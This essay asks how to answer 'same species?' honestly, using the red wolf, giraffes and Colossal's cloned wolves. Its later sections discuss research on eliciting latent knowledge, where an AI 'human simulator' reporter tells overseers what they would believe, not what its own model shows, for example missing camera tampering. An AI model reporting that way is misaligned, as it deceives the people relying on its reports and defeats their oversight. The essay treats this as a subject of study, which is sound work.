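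It was unclear whether the red wolf of the south-eastern United States met the definition. Some geneticists had concluded from whole genomes that it was a mixture of grey wolf and coyote, possibly a quite recent one. A subspecies would still have qualified for protection, but the agencies have no settled rule for hybrids. Congress asked for an independent review, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Evaluating the Taxonomic Status of the Mexican Gray Wolf and the Red Wolf* in 2019.

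The Academies' committee asked whether red wolves had once been distinct from grey wolves and coyotes, whether the living animals are distinct now, and whether the living ones descend from the earlier ones. It weighed form, behaviour and ecology as well as DNA. It concluded that the evidence supports treating the red wolf as a species, *Canis rufus*, though DNA from old specimens could change this assessment. The caveat was necessary because all captive-bred red wolves come from 14 animals that biologists caught after coyotes had begun to interbreed with the last wild ones. The report also recognised the Mexican grey wolf as a subspecies, which the Act treats as a species.

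The committee's answer is a good model for the conservation officer because it includes both a verdict and the evidence that could overturn it. Colossal has been less consistent about red wolves. Its April 2025 press release, reposted by Bionity as *Colossal Announces World’s First De-Extinction*, announced two litters of cloned red wolves. Colossal's *Why De-Extinction Is Good* calls them red "ghost" wolves, canids from the Gulf Coast that carry some of the red wolf's genetic legacy. An officer would learn much more from the second description about what he would be protecting.

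### Letting conservation choose the concept

Richard Frankham, Jonathan Ballou and colleagues argue in *Implications of different species concepts for conserving biodiversity* (2012) that the consequences for conservation should help decide which species concept to use. Small, isolated populations become inbred, and the usual remedy is to bring in animals from elsewhere. In 1995, wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas to breed with the few remaining Florida panthers, and the panthers recovered. Under the diagnosable version of the phylogenetic concept, many such populations would become separate species, and managers would hesitate to cross them. Frankham and colleagues therefore recommend defining species by substantial reproductive isolation, so that two populations count as separate species when crossing them would do harm.

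The zoologist Frank Zachos likewise warned in Nature in 2013 that splitting species puts conservation at risk. Part of his case is that taxonomists have based many new mammal species on weak data. Weak data is a reason to reject those splits whatever their effect on conservation.

The obvious worry is circularity. The officer consults a list of species to find out what there is to protect. If the people who compiled it classified species to secure the protection they favoured, he will mistake their policy preference for a fact. Many taxonomists conclude that they should classify first and leave the policy to others.

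David Ludwig argues in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal* (2016) that when the facts permit several classifications, social and practical aims often help decide between them. Stijn Conix makes a similar case about taxonomy and conservation, which he describes as interdependent. Both object to the ideal of value-free classification, so they don't oppose Frankham's approach outright. Reydon and Ereshefsky's *How to incorporate non-epistemic values into a theory of classification* (2022) also gives values a role, but requires a classification to be grounded in the world as well as useful for its purpose. On that view, conservationists may choose between interbreeding lineages and diagnosable ones according to their aims, because both exist, but they could not justify a category drawn up only to attract funds.

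Frankham's proposal meets this requirement. Whether it is needed is less clear, since an agency could permit crosses between closely related species when inbreeding threatens one of them. The Endangered Species Act also protects units smaller than a species, which reduces the pressure to call them species. It seems better to change the rules about species than to change species classifications to fit them, at least where legislators are willing. Where they aren't, a taxonomist who chooses a concept for the sake of conservation should say so, so that the officer can allow for it.

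### What the asker should get

When all the serious species concepts agree, an honest answer is a plain yes or no. A cat and an oak are different species, and telling a child that the question is hard would misinform her. The difficulty is deciding which concepts are serious, and Colossal would say that its own qualifies. There is no neutral test, but a concept has a better claim if biologists used it before the disputed case arose and if the person invoking it accepts what it implies about other cases.

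When the serious species concepts disagree, the answer should start with facts that don't depend on the word "species". The child can hear that the two giraffes can have calves together, that their DNA shows they have mostly lived apart for a very long time, and that scientists used to call them one species and now usually call them two. But people remember names much better than facts. Colossal's press release contained the facts about the edits, and the headlines still announced the return of the dire wolf. A careful speaker should therefore put the facts first and avoid a name that contradicts them, although they can't control what others repeat.

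The asker should also be told that someone chose where to draw the species boundary, and who it was. Critics of disclosing this can point to Colossal's remark that species are a human construct. If officials often hear that species boundaries involve choices, some will conclude that the boundaries are arbitrary and protect fewer animals. That risk is real, but a person who learns of the choice from an opponent will trust the list even less. It also helps to explain which comparisons the choice affects. It changes the answer for northern and reticulated giraffes, but not for giraffes and lions, or for a dire wolf and an edited grey wolf.

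Someone who gains from the verdict should disclose that interest and apply the same species concept when it goes against them. Pluralists can object that the second demand is too strong, since the right concept may differ between oaks and dandelions. But they can give a biological reason for the difference, such as asexual reproduction in dandelions. A company that judges its own animals by their looks but doesn't judge dog breeds that way should also give a biological reason.

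Finally, the answer should leave open what the asker has the authority to decide. The jurors in the whale oil case had the authority to decide what the law meant, but not how whales are classified. Still, an expert who tells a judge only that the meaning of "species" is up to her leaves her to guess at the biology. In the case of the giraffe skin, the expert could tell her that the animal was a reticulated giraffe, that zoologists generally used *Giraffa camelopardalis* for all giraffes when the legislature passed the ban in 2015, and that the IUCN narrowed the name ten years later. She could then decide whether the legislature meant the name as people used it then or as they use it now.

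## When the translator is a machine

The judge in the giraffe case can question the expert and consult another if she doubts him. People who ask an AI system the same question depend more on how its developers trained it. Developers usually reward answers that people have checked, but nobody knows in advance how the system will answer questions that people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful AI systems safe.

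### A predictor and a reporter

ARC imagines an AI system that runs a vault containing a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes the latest camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and approve plans that end with the diamond in place. But some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The predicted footage would look fine, even though the predictor's calculations must reflect the tampering somewhere for the prediction to be correct. ARC's problem is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" from those calculations.

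Developers could train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it still answers correctly in harder ones. To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's net has a single variable for where the diamond is. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from watching only the predicted footage.

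Both reporters answer correctly in the simple situations, so they get the same score in training. They disagree only when a thief has fooled the camera, and then the human simulator is wrong. If the people who supplied the training answers made mistakes, the human simulator would score higher than the other reporter, because it reproduces those mistakes.

### Questions that the problem leaves out

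ARC expects each variable in a person's net to be a function of variables in the predictor's. It also assumes a correct translation between the two exists, and worries only about whether training would reward it. This seems safe for the diamond, since a physicist who thinks in terms of atoms can still tell whether there is a chair in the room.

Christiano and colleagues chose tampering partly because facts about it are not "philosophically fraught". In their appendix on the problem statement, they count a wrong answer as a clear failure only if the question is unambiguously about something in the real world, both in the case at hand and in every relevant training example, and the right and wrong answers differ by much more than any vagueness in the words. "Are a giraffe and a lion the same species?" meets these conditions, but "Are northern and reticulated giraffes the same species?" does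 not, so a reporter's bad answer to it would not count against a proposed solution.

They call this restricted aim narrow elicitation and argue that it may be enough for safety. An AI system that keeps people safe gives them time to settle harder questions, and if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. The argument works less well for species. The boundary between two kinds of giraffe can be unclear when nothing has gone wrong, and a conservation officer dividing this year's money can't leave the question for later. The officer can still ask narrower questions, such as how often two populations exchange genes.

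Some of the borderline cases in the appendix on narrow elicitation also apply to animals. An AI system that represents the world as constantly changing fields may have no variable for a chair, but it should still answer yes when someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If somebody had secretly swapped the chair for a copy, a plain yes would be wrong, because the chair would look the same for a different reason. ARC cares less about whether an object counts as "the same" than about why it looks the same. Similarly, it may be unclear whether something assembled from scratch counts as a strawberry, but not whether it grew on a strawberry plant.

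A reporter that met this standard would be useful to biologists even if it never settled which species name to use. For example, if it said that bottom-feeding sticklebacks in different lakes are alike because they share an ancestor that no other sticklebacks have, it would probably be wrong whichever species concept the biologists used. Similarly, Colossal's pups grew from a grey wolf's edited cells, whatever people call them.

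ARC's example of miasma is closer to the older idea of a species. Suppose people believe that flu comes from bad air, or miasma, while the AI system's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, ARC would want the reporter to answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people explain by miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they treat the right behaviour as a question for philosophy rather than machine learning. Species are even harder because interbreeding, selection and common descent all help cause the pattern that people explain by saying that animals belong to one species. A rule of reporting whatever causes the pattern would therefore pick out several causes, which can give different answers about whether two animals belong to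 the same species.

### Two honest reporters

Suppose a predictor has accurate figures for gene flow, genetic divergence and niche for 1,000 pairs of populations. Its developers want a reporter that answers "are these the same species?", so they ask biologists for training answers. The biologists label only the 900 pairs on which they all agree. One candidate, the breeding reporter, answers yes if the two populations exchange genes freely. Another, the niche reporter, answers yes if they share a niche.

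| Number of pairs | Exchange genes freely? | Share a niche? | Breeding reporter | Niche reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Yes | Same species | Same species |
| 400 | No | No | Different species | Different species |
| 60 | Yes | No | Same species | Different species |
| 40 | No | Yes | Different species | Same species |

Both reporters match all 900 labels but give different answers for every one of the other 100 pairs. More labels of the same kind would not separate them, and neither would a test on agreed pairs that the developers had held back. If divergence is below 0.5 per cent in the 500 pairs, above 2 per cent in the 400 and in between for the rest, any reporter with a divergence cut-off between those two figures also matches every label.

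This resembles ARC's problem, because the training answers don't distinguish between reporters that will later behave differently. But in ARC's vault example, one reporter is right about the diamond and the other is wrong, and a person who walked in could see which. The breeding reporter and the niche reporter are both direct translators. Each correctly computes, from the predictor's variables, something that biologists mean by "same species", and studying the animals more closely wouldn't show which is right.

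Both problems can affect the same system. Suppose some pairs look identical in photographs but neither interbreed nor share a niche. The breeding and niche reporters both output "different species", while a human simulator, which imitates people looking at the photographs, outputs "same species". ARC had this kind of failure in mind, since the simulator's answer is inconsistent with the figures inside the predictor on either concept.

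### Trying to break the tie

ARC considers adding penalties to training that would favour the direct translator over the human simulator, such as a penalty for complexity. A human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's net. ARC does not think this solves the problem, because translation may become more complicated as the predictor's net grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

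A complexity penalty would choose between the two honest reporters for a bad reason. If the predictor stored gene flow as one number and niche as twenty, the breeding reporter would be simpler, so training would favour it. The developers would have adopted something like Mayr's concept because of how a model happened to store its figures. Users would then get a verdict based on one unstated concept, the kind of answer that served the judge worst.

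ARC also suggests comparing a reporter's answers across many inputs and penalising inconsistent ones. This would rule out some candidates. A reporter that answers yes if two populations either interbreed or share a niche matches all 900 labels, but it breaks transitivity, as in the case of the three oaks. A reporter that requires both conditions avoids this problem if each condition is transitive. The breeding reporter fails on the greenish warblers, and the consistency check does not determine whether developers should repair it by treating the ring as one species or by dividing it.

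The developers could instead ask biologists to label the disputed pairs. Suppose a zoologist labels 50 of them by breeding and an ecologist labels the other 50 by niche. Each of the two reporters now matches 950 of the 1,000 labels. A reporter that predicts which biologist labelled each pair, perhaps because one of them labelled all the birds, and applies that biologist's concept matches all 1,000. Training on honest labels from people with different concepts can therefore reward a system for predicting what people will say, as a human simulator does.

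Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical account of how much human feedback can reveal. They are concerned with what people value, but the algebra carries over to classification. They describe a person's ontology as a function that gives each course of events a strength for every feature the person cares about. The person's overall judgement is the sum of those strengths, each multiplied by a weight. For two populations, let *g* be 1 if they exchange genes freely and 0 if they don't, and let *n* be 1 if they share a niche and 0 if they don't. The strength of the judgement "same species" is then

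*a* × *g* + *b* × *n*

where *a* and *b* are the weights. In the 500 pairs this equals *a* + *b*, and in the 400 it equals 0. The labels fix *a* + *b* at 1 but leave *a* and *b* separately open. The breeding reporter sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 0, and the niche reporter does the reverse.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the situations people judge span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination of features that can arise. In the example, one reliable judgement about a disputed pair would be enough, since it would fix one weight and therefore the other. But this works only if the person judging has settled weights. Lang and Forré allow that people may lack full access to their own values, and someone who has never heard of rival species concepts may have no settled weights.

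### Honesty when a word has no single counterpart

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of ARC's worry. Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can't check answers about it directly. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world, given what it has observed.

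They show that if the evaluators would make mistakes in some situation outside training, feedback on a system's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback in training was correct. If the training method doesn't favour any one of several equally capable systems, it may produce one that predicts the evaluators' verdicts. If the evaluators make mistakes in training, and a system can learn the pattern in those mistakes, every fully capable system will predict their verdicts. The zoologist and the ecologist made no mistakes, but their mixed labels have much the same effect.

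The proofs assume that the people and the system share the same variables, and that each question refers to exactly one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this and ask what an honest answer would be if a question were about a variable that "does not map to anything in your world model".

For example, a follower of Linnaeus might ask whether two plants are the same species, meaning that they descend from the same created stock. Nothing in a modern model of evolution corresponds to a created stock. An honest system could reject the idea of a created stock and answer a related question, such as whether the plants still differ when grown from seed. To choose that question, the system has to guess why the person asked.

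A modern question about species has several readings, each corresponding to a different variable. The definition of honesty still applies to each reading separately, but a plain yes is not always honest even if yes is the more probable answer on every reading. Suppose a system gives a 60 per cent probability that two populations interbreed and, independently, a 60 per cent probability that they share a niche. The probability that both are true is 36 per cent, that neither is true 16 per cent, and that exactly one is true 48 per cent. The most likely case is that the two readings conflict, and a plain yes would conceal this.

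A single probability can mislead people in a similar way. If a system has conclusive evidence that two populations interbreed and that they occupy different niches, it might average the two species concepts' verdicts and report a 50 per cent chance that they are the same species. A reader could reasonably conclude that more research might settle the matter. That would be true of two unstudied populations, but the research on these two is complete.

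### When a concept splinters

The term "splintering" comes from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, who applies it to systems that replace one model of the world with a more detailed one. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, while the more accurate van der Waals equation distinguishes them by the volume their molecules take up. On Armstrong's account, a concept splinters when several natural ways of carrying it over to the new model give different answers in some cases.

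In one of his examples, a person trains a system to tell red cubes from blue eggs. Colour and shape always go together in training, so the labels do not show which one the person had in mind. This doesn't matter until a blue cube turns up. Gene flow and niche go together in the same way in the 900 labelled pairs.

Armstrong's remedy is concept extrapolation. The system generates several versions of a concept that fit the training data, then either has people choose the one they meant or acts cautiously on all of them. He cites a classifier that developers trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays, but that learned to find chest drains, a treatment for the condition. A better system would have produced a detector for each and had its developers choose the one they wanted.

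If asked what they wanted, the developers of the X-ray classifier could have answered at once, but someone who asks about species may not be able to. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't spelled out from preferences that are underdefined. Asking for feedback is enough only for the first kind. It would help the giraffe breeder but not the curious child, so the system would have to choose a species concept for the child or explain the disagreement.

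Generating the versions is also difficult. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to answer yes or no for the 100 disputed pairs, and all of them fit the labels. Armstrong wants only the natural ones, but his definition of "natural" relies on a loose notion of simplicity. Biologists have already done much of this work for species by proposing and criticising more than twenty definitions, but developers will have no such list for most words.

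Armstrong also recommends checking each new model against the original training data, not just the previous version of the concept. Suppose a system trained on animals learns to define "same species" by interbreeding. When it is later applied to bacteria, it extends the concept to groups that recombine, a natural step that biologists also took. But it has then lost the niche reading, which fitted the original labels equally well. Checking against those labels would recover that reading.

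### Reporters that may decline to answer

Developers could also allow the reporter a third answer, "ambiguous". A system that guards a diamond can choose plans that keep it intact, so it doesn't have to decide whether the diamond would still be the same one after a machine took it apart and rebuilt it molecule by molecule. A conservation system could likewise treat two populations as separate species whenever serious species concepts disagree. If the 1,000 invented pairs are unrelated to one another, the breeding reporter counts 1,440 species in total, the niche reporter 1,460, and the cautious system 1,500. The cautious total is about 4 per cent higher than the breeding reporter's, which seems a modest increase.

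Keeping populations separate can also be risky. A system that advised against crossing populations whenever it was unclear if they were the same species might rule out crosses like the one that revived the Florida panthers. If the system answered "ambiguous", wildlife managers would still have to decide whether to cross the two populations.

The reporter also has to recognise which cases are ambiguous, which may be harder than it looks. Suppose a method could take any set of clear cases and produce a reporter that never answers yes wrongly and settles at least one new case. Developers could add the new case to the set and repeat the process until every case was settled, including those that depend on what people care about. But the original clear cases seem to contain too little information about what people care about to determine those answers. A defender can plausibly reply that the process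 would stop before it reached such cases, but the method then needs some way of telling where to stop.

A thought experiment about surgery shows why that is difficult. If a robot surgeon turned a dog into its mirror image, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. A reporter that extended "undamaged" from ordinary cases to mirror images would be right about the diamond but wrong about the dog, because people want different things from each.

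A reporter could decline to answer questions about species too often as well as too seldom. If it treated the output of BPP as a serious reading of "species", it would call it ambiguous whether all living people are one species. That would be worse than silently choosing almost any standard concept, so someone has to decide which readings are serious before the reporter can treat disagreement among them as a reason to decline.

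### Whether species are natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell look for concepts that are sure to survive a change of theory. They consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain what they observe with different hidden variables, or latents, and ask when one agent can be certain that its latent is a function of the other's.

Their answer uses two parts of the world, such as two halves of an animal's genome. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions. It must mediate between the parts, meaning that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. It must also be redundant, meaning that either part alone reveals it.

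To see why this guarantees translation, suppose the other agent has a different latent that also mediates between the two halves of the genome, so the halves are independent once that latent is known. Each half alone still reveals the natural latent, and two independent things can both reveal a fact only if the fact is already settled. The other agent's latent must therefore already determine the natural one. *Natural Latents* shows that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. It concludes that someone with an old theory can ensure "forward-compatibility" with a new one by working with natural latents.

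In a sample of cats and oaks, the label "cat" or "oak" comes close to meeting both conditions. Any long stretch of DNA is enough to identify whether it came from a cat or an oak. Once the organism is known to be a cat, one half of its genome provides little information about the other half, provided that cats form one well-mixed population.

Many species do not form one well-mixed population. Suppose a species has a northern and a southern population, equally common in a sample, and each animal has one copy of each gene. Suppose also that each gene has a version carried by 90 per cent of northern animals and 10 per cent of southern ones. Across the whole species, the frequency of that version is 50 per cent, so if the genes were independent, an animal would carry the version common in the north at both of two chosen genes 25 per cent of the time. The true figure is 41 per cent, because northern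 animals usually carry it at both. The species label therefore does not mediate between the genes, but the population label does. Guessing an animal's population from a single gene is right only nine times in ten, but a majority vote over 25 genes is wrong less than once in a million.

When applied to genomes, the conditions tend to pick out populations, as BPP does. In a ring of populations like the warblers', where most neighbours grade into each other, the closest thing to a natural latent may be a bird's position around the ring, which has no obvious boundaries.

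The conditions give a different result for other parts of the world. Leaf shape and soil both help show whether a tree is a bur oak or a swamp white oak, and may be roughly independent once a botanist knows which it is, so that distinction could be close to a natural latent over leaves and soil. If Van Valen was right that the two oaks exchange many genes, the distinction would not be a natural latent over most of their DNA. Wentworth and Lorell say that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. "Species" seems to refer to different natural latents on different occasions, so an AI system could translate each of them reliably and still have no basis for choosing between them.

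### What trained models represent

The invented predictor had exact figures for gene flow, divergence and niche. Trained models are less tidy, but some represent relationships between species. In 2025, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, examined Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. They reported that its internal representations of bacterial species lie on a curved surface, and that distances along this surface roughly match evolutionary distances.

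BioCLIP 2, an image model from the same year, was trained to match pictures of organisms with their taxonomic names. Its internal arrangement of species also turned out to reflect ecological differences that the names don't mention, such as beak size among Darwin's finches. A model like this may contain some of the information a niche reporter would need, even though it wasn't trained on niches.

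How a model represents species also depends on the names or codes people give it. *Hierarchical Conditioning of Diffusion Models Using Tree-of-Life for Studying Species Evolution* (2024) compares ways of telling an image generator which species to draw. When the researchers used a plain label for each species, the distances between species inside the model did not match the tree of life at all. Scientific names gave a noticeably better match because they include the genus. The match was closest when the researchers built the tree into the codes for the species. A model that learns from scientific names will therefore reflect some of the taxonomists' decisions, and its distances might change if taxonomists moved a species to another genus.

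Building a tree from a model involves further choices. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) builds trees from the distances between protein sequences inside several models and compares them with the true tree. The trees from a model called HyperEvoGen came closest. Two of the implementations represent sequences in spaces with different geometries, so they define the distance between two sequences differently. Neither this study nor the one on image generators tests where one species ends and another begins. Even a perfect tree would not settle that, as the rival counts of giraffe species show.

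Developers could test a language model by asking whether pairs on which the concepts conflict, such as *E. coli* and *Shigella*, are the same species, and changing only who is asking and why. Since no single yes or no would be correct, they could check whether the answer tells a doctor which disease to expect and a geneticist how the strains are related. They should also include pairs like a giraffe and a lion, because a model that hedged about those would have learned to avoid the question.
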